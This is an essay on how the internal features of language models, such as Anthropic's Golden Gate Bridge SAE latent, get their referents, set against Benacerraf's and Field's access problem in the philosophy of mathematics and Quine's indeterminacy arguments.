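# How we can know what the internal features of a neural network refer to

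## Features, labels and referents

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Much of this work involves finding an internal unit, working out which inputs make it active and what changes when its activity changes, and then writing a short description of it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "error in code" or "sycophantic praise". The description is a label, and the person or machine that assigns it is an interpreter. A label reads like a statement of what the unit is about, and the thing it is about (an object, a property, a kind) is the unit's referent. Philosophers have long asked what gives words, maps and brain states their referents. The same question applies to neural networks, where researchers can record every internal quantity and still be unsure of the answer.

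### Activations, directions and probes

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer revises the list, and the last layer uses it to predict the next token. Anyone who runs the model can print out the activations, but a reader can't tell what they mean by looking at the raw numbers.

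Researchers first tried to interpret neurons one at a time. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number, and some neurons track something recognisable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length. Many other neurons don't track any single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in a vision network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

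A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more items than it has neurons by giving each item its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the space of the network's activations. A list of D activations is a point in a D-dimensional space, and a direction in that space gives each activation a weight, so the weighted sum is a single score. In a toy network with two activations, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the state (3, 4) a score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and the state (4, −3) a score of 0. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the network can represent many items separately, with some interference between them. The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*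 (2026) treats most current tools for reading representations as applications of it.

One of those tools, the probe, starts from a property the researcher has already chosen, such as past tense. The researcher collects sentences in the past and present tense, records the activations x that each produces, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive for the past and negative for the present. The weights are a direction, and the researcher chose its label before fitting them. If the probe sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about tense, but the network may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to language models whose activations encode linguistic properties that their training task never required.

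### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works the other way round: it produces directions first, and the interpreter looks for labels afterwards. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a latent. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), latent number *i* has an encoder vector **e**ᵢ and a decoder vector **d**ᵢ. The encoder computes how active the latent is on a given activation vector **x**:

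$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number by zero, so a latent is either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the latents that are active:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here bᵢ and **c** are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

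$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\Big]$$

The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The other term penalises activity, which pushes the SAE to use few latents at a time, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the squared term. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every **d**ᵢ to compensate.

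This loss includes no words, pictures or facts about the world. The SAE learns whatever dictionary compresses the activations well, and the dictionary's entries have numbers but no names. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are really composed of such units or whether the units are a convenient description after the fact, but they took the recurrence of similar units in different models as some evidence that networks are composed of them.

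### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported results from applying SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents, the most famous of which is latent 31164353. Roughly 65 per cent of the latents never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, and together these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

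This latent's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team fed in the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, the latent had the highest average activation of any in every language. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. It responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and various monuments. To measure how well the proposed description fit the latent, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activating passages from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). The passages with strong activations scored high.

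Amplifying the latent steers the model, meaning it changes what the model writes. The team held the latent at ten times its highest recorded activation while the model wrote its answer. When asked about its physical form, the model ordinarily answered that it had none, but with the latent amplified it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a note that accompanied a 24-hour public demonstration, reports that the altered model advised a user with ten dollars to spend it on the bridge toll, and wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge in fog. The team had chosen the latent's description by looking only at inputs that activate it, and then amplified it in conversations where it was inactive, so the match between the description and the steered answers is some evidence that the description is correct.

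*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the latent's name fits only very high activations, which the post estimates by eye from the graph at under 10 per cent of the total. It points out that the bridge is irrelevant to a median activating passage by Anthropic's own grading scale. Templeton and colleagues had anticipated this objection, replying that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. The objection does weaken the name as a summary of everything the latent does. It is less clear whether it weakens the claim that the latent is *about* the bridge, since fog or a ferry can make a person think of the bridge without the thought being about fog or ferries.

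That shows how much a label adds to the underlying facts. Templeton and colleagues describe the activating inputs as descriptions of the bridge or references to it. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's announcement of the work, describes matching features to concepts. The label names a bridge. A class of texts and pictures, a concept and a steel structure are different things, and the activation records and steering results on their own seem compatible with the feature referring to any of them.

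If a latent has a referent, it can also be wrong. Suppose the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent became strongly active on a photograph of the red suspension bridge in Lisbon. If the label merely abbreviates a list of activating inputs, the photograph is one more item on the list. If the latent refers to the bridge in San Francisco, the network has mistaken one bridge for another. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes the possibility of misrepresentation a condition for representing anything, along with carrying information and being useful to the system. The latent's weak activations on other landmarks show how hard that condition is to apply. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations: the strength of the activation may express the network's confidence, the latent may weakly cover related ideas, other directions may interfere with it, the SAE may have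 separated features badly, or the label may be slightly off. A weak response to Alcatraz is a fault on some of these explanations and normal on others.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" has made it harder to distinguish what is inside a network from what it refers to, because researchers have used the word for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a 2024 post by the philosopher Iwan Williams, collects examples from two founding papers of the field. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that features "are connected by weights", which puts them inside the network, but also wrote of "dog related features, including heads", which are on dogs. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for things in the picture, such as a left-facing curve, but also used it for directions in activation space.

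Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal item that does the representing, from its content, which is what the item represents. With a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) shows that this distinction splits one muddled research question into two. The first is which contents a model represents, for example whether a language model carries information about causes in the world or only about which words tend to occur together. The second is which vehicles, such as neurons or directions, carry a given content. Someone could know a great deal about the vehicles and still be wrong about the contents.

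Recent papers still define "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts some concept and causally affects its expression. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it only as a subspace and leave experiments to determine whether a given subspace means anything. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word only for an SAE's units and treats their relation to human concepts as an open question. The last two definitions suit an inquiry into labels better, because tying every feature to a concept by definition assumes part of the answer. Under these definitions, a feature is the vehicle, an item inside the network that an interpreter takes to represent something, and the thing represented, such as a bridge, is the referent.

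Descriptions with different content usually have different referents, but they can share one. "The Golden Gate Bridge" and "the bridge from San Francisco to Marin County" refer to the same object, and a feature's content might be closer to one description than to the other.

### Response, reference and knowledge

A fuel gauge helps to separate three questions that a label conflates: what something responds to, what it refers to, and how we can find out what it refers to. The needle responds to an electric current from a float in the tank. It refers to the amount of fuel, presumably because that is what engineers built it to show and what drivers use it for. A mechanic who has never seen the manual can find this out by checking the fuel level with a stick and comparing it with the needle.

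The question of response is which inputs activate a feature and what the feature does to later computation. Experiments can answer this, at least in principle. The question of reference is which facts make the feature stand for one thing and not another, and an answer to that is a theory of content. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation of cats represent *cats* and not *dogs* or *cat-shaped things*. They list the possible grounds as the feature's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles. Nobody designed latent 31164353 to indicate a bridge, so we cannot appeal to a designer's intention as we can with the gauge. The question of knowledge is how an interpreter could tell that a proposed referent is the right one.

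Knowing everything about how a feature responds would not by itself settle what it refers to. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes a 1974 puzzle from David Lewis, in which an interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man, Karl, and must work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Interpretability researchers have nearly all such facts about a network, since they can read every weight and activation, but they still need a principle for inferring meanings from those facts.

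Whether a feature has a referent is also a different question from whether anyone can know what that referent is. If what a feature refers to depends on its history in training, and the developer has deleted the training records, the feature may have a definite referent that nobody can now establish. But knowing what something refers to doesn't always require a theory of reference. People knew that "Paris" refers to Paris for centuries before anyone had such a theory. So an interpreter might know that some labels are correct without being able to say what makes them correct, provided there is some other way to check them.

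### Independent access

Independent access to a referent is a way to learn about it without relying on the feature being interpreted, just as a mechanic can check the oil with a dipstick. Such access comes in degrees.

The bridge is the easy case because anyone can photograph it, walk across it or look it up. An interpreter can therefore sort pictures by whether they show the bridge before seeing how the feature sorts them. Disagreements between the two sortings are informative because the first doesn't depend on the feature. Claude 3 Opus could likewise grade the activating passages because it had its own information about the bridge. Training a probe always requires such independent access, because someone must sort the examples first.

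An interpreter can't photograph the number seven to test a feature labelled "seven", but can show the network seven apples, the numeral, or the sum 3 + 4, and can work out by counting or calculation which inputs involve the number. Templeton and colleagues did a similar test with a feature for addition. It became active on the names of computer functions that add, including one that adds only by calling another function. When they amplified the feature on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3. The researchers could tell by arithmetic which functions add, without relying on the feature. The interpreter therefore has independent access to what the label describes, but the nature of that access is disputed. Neither the apples nor the numeral is the number itself, and it is an old puzzle what relation, if any, connects a person who calculates with the number.

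The hardest case is a pattern that only the model has picked up. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that form a coherent unit inside a network but have no natural human description, and they note that researchers have hardly begun to study them. An interpreter can list the inputs that activate such a feature but, without an independent way to classify those inputs, can't tell a correct activation from a mistaken one. Joshi and colleagues compare the interpreter to someone holding two iron filings, one of them magnetised, who can't tell them apart by looking or weighing and needs a magnet to do so.

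Researchers may later find a way to check a pattern independently of the network, even if none exists now. Until they do, the label rests on the feature's own behaviour. Joshi and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which chess grandmasters improved by studying concepts that researchers had extracted from a network. Players can test such concepts on a chessboard without consulting the network. Hu and colleagues call for similar tests in science. They treat a mechanism found inside a model as a source of hypotheses about the world. To show whether the structure exists outside the model, researchers need new datasets, experiments or measurements that are, where possible, independent of it.

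What would make a label for an internal feature correct, and how could anyone know that it is, especially when nobody can examine the referent except through the model? Philosophy of mathematics has the most carefully worked-out version of this problem. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf argued that if mathematical statements are about objects with which nobody has any causal contact, it is hard to explain how mathematicians know that the statements are true. An interpreter who labels a feature "seven" seems to face the same problem. With a network, though, the interpreter has excellent access to the feature, and the doubtful connection may be between the feature and the number, between the interpreter and the number, or both.

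## Benacerraf's access problem for mathematical truth

Most people think that 2 + 3 = 5 is true and that they know it. *Mathematical Truth* (Benacerraf, 1973) presents a dilemma about explaining both. Accounts of mathematical truth either make it difficult to explain how people know any mathematics, or explain the knowledge but fail as accounts of truth. Benacerraf didn't doubt that people know some mathematics. He objected that philosophers had explained mathematical truth and mathematical knowledge separately, in ways that didn't fit together.

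### Cities and perfect numbers

Benacerraf compared two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. The sentence "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17" is true, since 28, 496 and 8,128 are all perfect. It seems to have the same structure as "There are at least three large cities older than New York". In both, at least three things of some kind stand in some relation to a named thing. The sentence about cities is true because "New York" names something and at least three large cities are older than it. If the sentence about numbers works the same way, it is true only if "17" also names something and at least three perfect numbers are greater than it, which requires that numbers exist.

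Benacerraf had two main reasons for treating the sentences alike. First, he thought truth should be the same thing in mathematics as elsewhere. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to define truth for a language by saying what its names refer to and which things its predicates apply to, and Benacerraf thought this was the only workable general account. Second, inferences can combine the two kinds of sentence. If a country has 28 large cities, and 28 is a perfect number, then the number of large cities in that country is perfect. This clearly follows, but the inference would need some special justification if "28" named something in one premise and were only a mark on paper in the other.

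Some philosophers deny that Tarski's definition of truth commits anyone to the existence of numbers. *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the argument doesn't need Tarski's definition. It needs only one of two claims: that a name in a true sentence refers to something, or that a true sentence of the form "there is an X" requires an X to exist.

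Mathematical platonism is the view that mathematical objects exist, are abstract, and are independent of human minds and languages. The number 17, if it exists, is abstract in that it has no location, age or physical effects. It also seems independent of us, since 17 would apparently be prime even if no one had ever counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* treats existence, abstractness and independence as separate claims, which is useful because some replies to Benacerraf drop only one of them.

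### The causal requirement

Benacerraf also required that an account of mathematical truth allow for mathematical knowledge. He favoured a causal account, on which knowing that a sentence is true requires some causal relation to the things it is about. In his example, Hermione knows that the black object in her hand is a truffle. Her belief must be true, and in the normal case the fact that the object is a truffle must also help cause her belief. He supported the causal requirement by noting that when we think someone couldn't possibly know a thing, and we find no fault with their reasoning, we often argue that they were never in a position to get the evidence.

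Benacerraf also held a causal theory of reference. On the usual version, someone names a thing in an initial baptism, and other people acquire the name from earlier users in a chain that leads back to the thing. When Hermione knowingly says that the object is a truffle, one causal link lets her word refer to truffles and another lets her know that the object is one.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

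1. Mathematical sentences have the same kind of semantics as other sentences, so the sentence about perfect numbers is about numbers.
2. Numbers are abstract and have no causal powers.
3. Nobody can know that a sentence is true without some causal relation to what it is about.
4. So nobody knows that there are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

But we do know this, so something in the argument must be wrong. The causal theory of reference makes the problem worse. If a word refers only through a causal link, "17" doesn't refer to anything, and it is unclear how anyone could even think about the number, let alone think something true about it.

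### What each way out gives up

One response to the access problem starts from how people gain mathematical knowledge. Mathematicians learn theorems from proofs, which they can write down and check. If being true just is being provable from certain axioms, there is little mystery about how they find out what is true. Benacerraf called such views "combinatorial" because they define truth by how symbols are arranged, without appealing to what the symbols refer to.

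These views have a technical difficulty. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system with a listable set of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentences neither provable nor refutable. If truth is provability, those sentences are neither true nor false. Allowing rules of inference with infinitely many premises can fix this, but nobody can check an infinitely long proof, and the views were attractive because people can check proofs.

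Benacerraf's own objection would stand even without Gödel's theorem. Someone could label as "true" every sentence of set theory that contains an even number of horseshoes (the logical symbol ⊃), but the label would have nothing to do with truth. Anyone who defines truth as provability has to explain why proof is any better than counting horseshoes, and Benacerraf thought the explanation had to depend on what the sentences are about. The view that mathematicians make axioms true by convention has the same fault. Laying down conventions doesn't guarantee truth, because they can turn out to be inconsistent, and even consistency doesn't guarantee it.

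Another response is to keep the platonist account of truth and look for a different source of knowledge. Gödel thought that we have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf liked that Gödel saw the need for a link between sets and our knowledge of them. But we can at least begin to explain eyesight by tracing light from an object to the eye and the brain, and Gödel offered nothing comparable for sets. *Intuition and Observation* adds that the analogy with perception also fails in practice, since scientists nearly always agree about their observations while mathematical intuitions openly conflict.

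Another response is to deny that we have mathematical knowledge. Hartry Field, a fictionalist, thinks that there are no numbers, so the sentence about perfect numbers is literally false. "Every number has a successor" is true on his view, but only because there are no numbers to be exceptions. Benacerraf never drew this conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* point out, he presented a dilemma for everyone, whereas Field uses the difficulty about knowledge as an objection to platonism.

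### Field's problem without the causal theory

The causal requirement proved to be the weakest premise in Benacerraf's argument. Alvin Goldman, whose 1967 paper Benacerraf cited, had limited his causal theory to empirical knowledge and later gave it up even for that. The theory has trouble with general truths and with the future. I can know that the kettle will boil in a few minutes, although the boiling can't have caused my belief. Benacerraf had allowed for such cases by saying that we infer these truths from things we have had contact with. That is sensible, but it weakens the requirement a good deal. A knower then needs contact with suitable evidence, not with every object the belief concerns, and a platonist can ask why a proof or a successful calculation isn't suitable evidence.

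David Lewis argued more bluntly that mathematics refutes any causal account of knowledge offered as fully general. This will persuade Platonists but not their opponents, because the two sides disagree about whether we have knowledge of causally inert objects. The causal theory of reference also gives Benacerraf less support than he needed. It mainly describes how a name passes from one speaker to another, so it leaves open whether the original baptism must involve causal contact with the thing named.

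Few philosophers thought that the problem had gone away. In *Realism, Mathematics and Modality* (1989), Field restated it without any theory of knowledge. He asked platonists to explain why the following holds for nearly every mathematical sentence that one might put in place of *p*:

> If most mathematicians accept "*p*", then *p*.

Mathematicians accept most theorems because they can prove them from axioms, and valid proofs preserve truth, so the remaining task is to explain why the axioms they accept are true. Field thought he could explain why the axioms are consistent, since mathematicians discover contradictions over time and revise the axioms that lead to them. But a consistent set of claims can still be false. He argued that if numbers and sets have no connection with us, it seems impossible even in principle to explain why our axioms describe them correctly. That would undermine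 the belief in such objects, whatever other reasons we have for it.

Field grants, for the sake of argument, that mathematical objects exist and that mathematicians have some justification for their beliefs, so his challenge differs from ordinary scepticism. He asks only for an explanation that makes sense from the platonist's own point of view. We can give one for perception. Evolutionary theory and neuroscience explain how people came to have working eyes, although both rely on observation and would not convince someone who doubted all observation.

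Against Field's version, John Burgess and Gideon Rosen argue that the correlation reduces to two facts: the full hierarchy of sets exists, and mathematicians believe that it does. One true belief is less surprising than thousands. Øystein Linnebo points out that some correlations have good explanations that aren't causal. For example, a mathematical proof explains why a first-order theory is consistent exactly when it has a model (a structure in which it is true). However, both sides of that correlation are mathematical, while one side of Field's is psychological, so the example shows only that non-causal explanations exist. Nutting denies that Field improved on Benacerraf at all. On her reading, Field assumes that the explanation must be causal, which comes close to the premise he wanted to avoid.

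### Safety, sensitivity and explanation

In *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, Clarke-Doane (2016) asks what it would take to explain reliability in the sense Field wants. The explanation must be one that platonists apparently can't give, and their failure to give it must be a reason to abandon their beliefs. Clarke-Doane considers several readings and argues that none meets both conditions.

On one reading of the access problem, platonists must show that mathematical beliefs are *safe*, meaning that they could not easily have been false. A true belief can be unsafe because the facts might easily have been different while the belief stayed the same, but this can't happen if mathematical truths are necessary, as most philosophers think. It can also be unsafe because we might easily have formed a different belief about the same facts. But natural selection may have made our most basic mathematical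 beliefs more or less inevitable, and the rest of mathematics may follow as the best way to systematise them. Clarke-Doane admits that this is speculative. Evolution more plausibly gave us beliefs about how many predators are behind a bush than beliefs about pure numbers. Still, showing that our mathematical beliefs are safe doesn't look impossible in principle.

*Sensitivity* is a different condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives Robert Nozick's version, in which B(*p*) means that the person believes *p* by the method actually used:

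$$\neg p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B(p)$$

The condition is that if *p* had been false, the person would not have believed it. My belief that it is raining meets this condition if I would have noticed a dry street. On the standard account of such conditionals, we check whether the person lacks the belief in the closest possible situations where *p* is false. If *p* is a necessary truth, there are no such situations, so the condition holds trivially.

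That seems too easy, and one might ask instead what we would have believed if, impossibly, arithmetic had been different. Clarke-Doane replies that if we judged beliefs this way, we would have to give up far more than mathematics. If, again impossibly, atoms arranged in the shape of a car had not composed a car, we would still have believed that they did. If this undermines our belief about what composes a car, it seems to undermine the belief that there is a car in the drive as well.

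Another possibility is that mathematical facts must help to explain why we have our mathematical beliefs. Mark Steiner argued in 1973 that they do, in a way, because any scientific theory that explains how someone came to have a belief will use some arithmetic. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggests a more direct role. On his view, people who believed that 2 + 3 = 4 would not have survived, because 2 + 3 is 5. This is debatable, but again it doesn't look impossible in principle. And if our beliefs were both safe and sensitive, it is hard to see why we should abandon them merely because the facts did not help to produce them.

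The last point rests on what Clarke-Doane calls Modal Security, the principle that information can undermine all of our beliefs of a certain kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. He tests it with an imagined machine that sorts sentences into logically valid and invalid ones. We trust its last five answers, all "valid", and then learn that it was stuck. The five sentences may be necessarily valid, and a stuck machine could not easily have given another answer, yet we should surely stop relying on it. Clarke-Doane answers that the machine could easily have come to an invalid sentence and called it valid, so our beliefs about validity as a whole were not safe. This answer works only if beliefs about validity form a genuine kind and "the last belief we got from the machine" doesn't, and he concedes that he needs a principled way to draw that line. Clarke-Doane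 and Baras (2020) defend the principle in *Modal Security* against six objections, and also against the worry that justification needs some real connection between beliefs and facts.

Berry, in *Coincidence Avoidance and Formulating the Access Problem*, agrees that a platonist can explain reliability in Field's sense, but argues that the explanation does nothing to relieve the original worry. The explanation is that mathematicians reliably believe what follows from certain axioms, and those axioms are necessary truths, so mathematicians reliably believe truths. This would be a good explanation in some settings. For example, an anthropologist might use it to explain why a newly contacted community is so good at arithmetic.

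Berry's clearest example comes from ethics. Suppose that natural selection, wherever intelligence evolves, makes creatures value being exactly twice as generous to close family as to others, and that it is a necessary moral truth that they ought to be. Creatures who believe this moral truth are then extremely reliable about it, and their beliefs are safe. Anyone would still want to know why the ratio that evolution produces happens to match the one that morality requires. Berry concludes that we shouldn't identify the access problem with a failure to explain reliability. On her account, a realist theory faces an access problem to the extent that it requires an extra coincidence between beliefs and facts that less realist theories don't need.

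Clarke-Doane could object that the match between our mathematical beliefs and the truth isn't a coincidence in any statistical sense. If a mathematical truth has probability 1, and the probability that we believe it is close to 1, then the probability that we believe it *and* it is true is also close to 1. Berry argues that we can't dismiss coincidences just because they involve necessary truths, since mathematicians rely, often successfully, on a sense of what calls for explanation in their own work. She doesn't offer a rival definition of coincidence. Her version of the access problem seems to me the most defensible, though it is more modest than Field's. It gives us a reason to lower our confidence in platonism until the coincidence is explained, and how much to lower it depends on how well the rival theories do.

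### Replies on behalf of mathematical knowledge

Many philosophers have tried to supply the missing explanation, and one popular reply appeals to science. Physics apparently can't do without numbers, so the observations that support physics also support the existence of numbers, even without causal contact with them. This gives us a reason to believe in numbers, but Field was already willing to grant that we have one. Clarke-Doane's *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* separates the challenge to justify our beliefs in some area from the challenge to explain why they are reliable. Physics isn't why most mathematicians accepted their axioms, so its success doesn't readily explain how they came to choose true ones. The reply also covers only the mathematics that scientists use, which Field thinks is a fairly small part of the subject. A defender can answer that the unused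 parts belong to the best overall theory of the used parts, but this is less convincing for the higher reaches of set theory.

Mark Balaguer defends full-blooded platonism, the view that every mathematical object that could possibly exist does exist, so every consistent mathematical theory correctly describes some of them. For example, the standard axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Balaguer holds that it is true of some sets and false of others. On this view, mathematicians can't easily go wrong, because they only have to avoid contradiction. The view goes beyond the theorem that every consistent first-order theory has a model. In *Set-Theoretic Pluralism and the Benacerraf Problem*, Clarke-Doane quotes Field to explain that the pluralist thinks the different concepts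 of set all apply to real objects, in the ordinary sense of "apply".

Field accepts that this view solves the problem. Clarke-Doane doubts that it improves much on ordinary platonism, because it can show that our beliefs are safe only by assuming that the mathematical truths are the same in all nearby possible situations, and ordinary platonists may be able to show the same with that assumption. A more basic difficulty is why we should think all these objects exist. *Realism and Anti-Realism in Mathematics*, Balaguer's defense of the view, concludes that we have no good reason to prefer it to fictionalism. If that is right, he has explained how we could know about mathematical objects if enough of them existed, but has left open whether any do.

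Structuralists say that mathematics is about patterns, and people are good at recognising patterns. Stewart Shapiro's example begins with a row of strokes:

> |, ||, |||

The letters A, B, C have the same pattern as the row of three entries, and a child can learn to see what they have in common. We can then arrive at the structure of all the natural numbers by reflecting on how such patterns are ordered. This is a plausible account of how people learn to count. But structures, like numbers, cannot cause anything, and every row of strokes anyone has seen is finite. Field would want an explanation of the further step from these finite rows to the thought that the series goes on without end.

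Bob Hale and Crispin Wright think that we can get at numbers through a definition. They use a principle named after David Hume, in which #F stands for the number of Fs:

$$\#F = \#G \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{the Fs and the Gs can be paired off one to one}$$

A waiter who puts one fork beside each plate knows that the number of forks is the number of plates, even if he hasn't counted either. According to Hale and Wright, the two sides of the principle have the same content, and someone who understands pairing can learn facts about numbers this way. Benacerraf had already objected that laying down a definition of this sort doesn't ensure that it is true. Forks and plates can be paired off whether or not there are any numbers. If there are none, "the number of forks" refers to nothing and the principle fails. We would therefore need a reason to think numbers exist before we could rely on the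 principle, unless its two sides do have the same content. But if they do, it is puzzling how a fact about forks and plates could include an abstract object.

Kit Fine and Audrey Yap avoid this objection by saying that our definitions bring mathematical objects into existence. Companies and laws also exist because people set them up, and nobody finds it mysterious that people know about them. But if mathematical objects depend on us in this way, it is harder to say that 28 was a perfect number before anyone had thought of it, which is part of what most platonists wanted to say.

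### Knowing truths and picking out referents

Benacerraf's double causal requirement combined two kinds of access. Access to a *referent* is the ability to think or talk about that thing in particular. Access to *truths* about it is a way of getting beliefs about it right. A person can have one with very little of the other. "The first child born in the year 2200" presumably picks out somebody, but we know almost nothing about who that is. In ethics or logic, one can hold that there are truths without positing special moral or logical objects for them to be about. Field's question about reliability still arises there, because it depends on the truths being independent of us, not on their involving strange objects.

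Lewis argued that if *p* is a necessary truth, nobody who believes *p* can be mistaken. This takes reference for granted, because it doesn't explain why the sentence "28 is perfect" expresses that particular truth. Linnebo uses this gap to make it less trivial to ask whether mathematicians' beliefs are sensitive to the truth. The truth about 28 could not have been otherwise, but the *sentence* could have meant something false, and we can sensibly ask whether mathematicians would still have accepted it. Answering that question requires some account of how the use of a word fixes what it refers to. Burgess and Rosen caution against asking for too much here, since nobody has a complete account of how "the Rock of Gibraltar" gets its referent either. But a mathematician who could recite every truth of arithmetic might still be unable to say which objects the numbers are, a problem Benacerraf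 raised in his 1965 paper on numbers and sets.

### The argument as a schema

Nothing in Field's reasoning is peculiar to mathematics. For any domain, and any group of people with beliefs about it, an access argument has three parts:

1. **Reliability.** Most of the group's beliefs about the domain are true.
2. **No link.** The facts in the domain don't depend on the group's beliefs, and nothing seems to connect those facts with the beliefs.
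3. **Demand for explanation.** So extensive a match needs an explanation. If none seems possible even in principle, that counts against the beliefs, or against the theory of what they are about.

Philosophers have used arguments of this form against realism about morality, possibility and logic. One can respond by denying that the beliefs are reliable, as Field does for mathematics, or by finding a link between the beliefs and the facts. The link might be causal, as with truffles, or the facts might depend on the believers, as with the rules of chess. Baras, in *Our Reliability Is In Principle Explainable*, accepts that realists are committed to a match between beliefs and facts and argues that they can in principle explain it.

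Clarke-Doane's way of resisting the demand works only where the truths are necessary and the believers were unlikely to end up with different beliefs. Suppose someone has detailed beliefs, which happen to be right, about today's weather on a planet from which no signal has ever reached us. The weather could easily have been different, and the person would still have held the same beliefs. The beliefs are therefore neither safe nor sensitive, and anyone who learned that their beliefs came about this way should give them up.

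## Why the same evidence fits many assignments of referents

In *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), Benacerraf asked which objects the numbers are. The same question arises for feature labels, because an interpreter might know every fact about when a feature is active and still find that several referents fit them equally well.

### Two ways to build numbers out of sets

Mathematicians can define the natural numbers as sets in more than one way. Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann both defined 0 as the empty set, ∅. Zermelo defined each later number as the set containing only the previous number, while von Neumann defined it as the set of all smaller numbers.

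| Number | Zermelo | Von Neumann |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {{∅}} | {∅, {∅}} |
| 3 | {{{∅}}} | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} |

Benacerraf imagined two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory first and are then told which sets the numbers are. Ernie learns von Neumann's definition and Johnny learns Zermelo's. They agree about every sum and every prime. Then Ernie notices that 1 is a member of 3, and Johnny says this is false, because his 3 has only one member, 2.

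Neither child has made a mistake in arithmetic. Arithmetic depends only on which number comes first and which comes next, and both series of sets have a first item and exactly one next item after each. Any arithmetical sentence that is true of one series is therefore true of the other. But 3 can't be both sets, since one has a single member and the other has three. Benacerraf found no good reason to prefer either definition, and concluded that numbers aren't sets. The same reasoning works against any other series of objects, so he also concluded that numbers aren't objects, and that arithmetic describes a structure that all such series share.

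Even if numbers are objects of their own kind, as a platonist can reply, that doesn't explain how anyone's use of "3" picks out those objects and not another series with the same structure. An interpreter who labels a feature "three" has the same difficulty, since no test with apples or sums could favour one series over another. This hardly matters here, because nobody needs the label to settle whether 1 is a member of 3.

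### Rabbits and rabbit parts

W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that pointing helps less than one might expect, so the problem may not be special to numbers, which nobody can point at. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, and anyone who points at one of these also points at the others.

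The linguist could try asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, since a single rabbit has many parts. But the linguist must first translate the word for "same". Someone who thinks "gavagai" means a rabbit part can translate that word as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and then every answer fits both translations of "gavagai".

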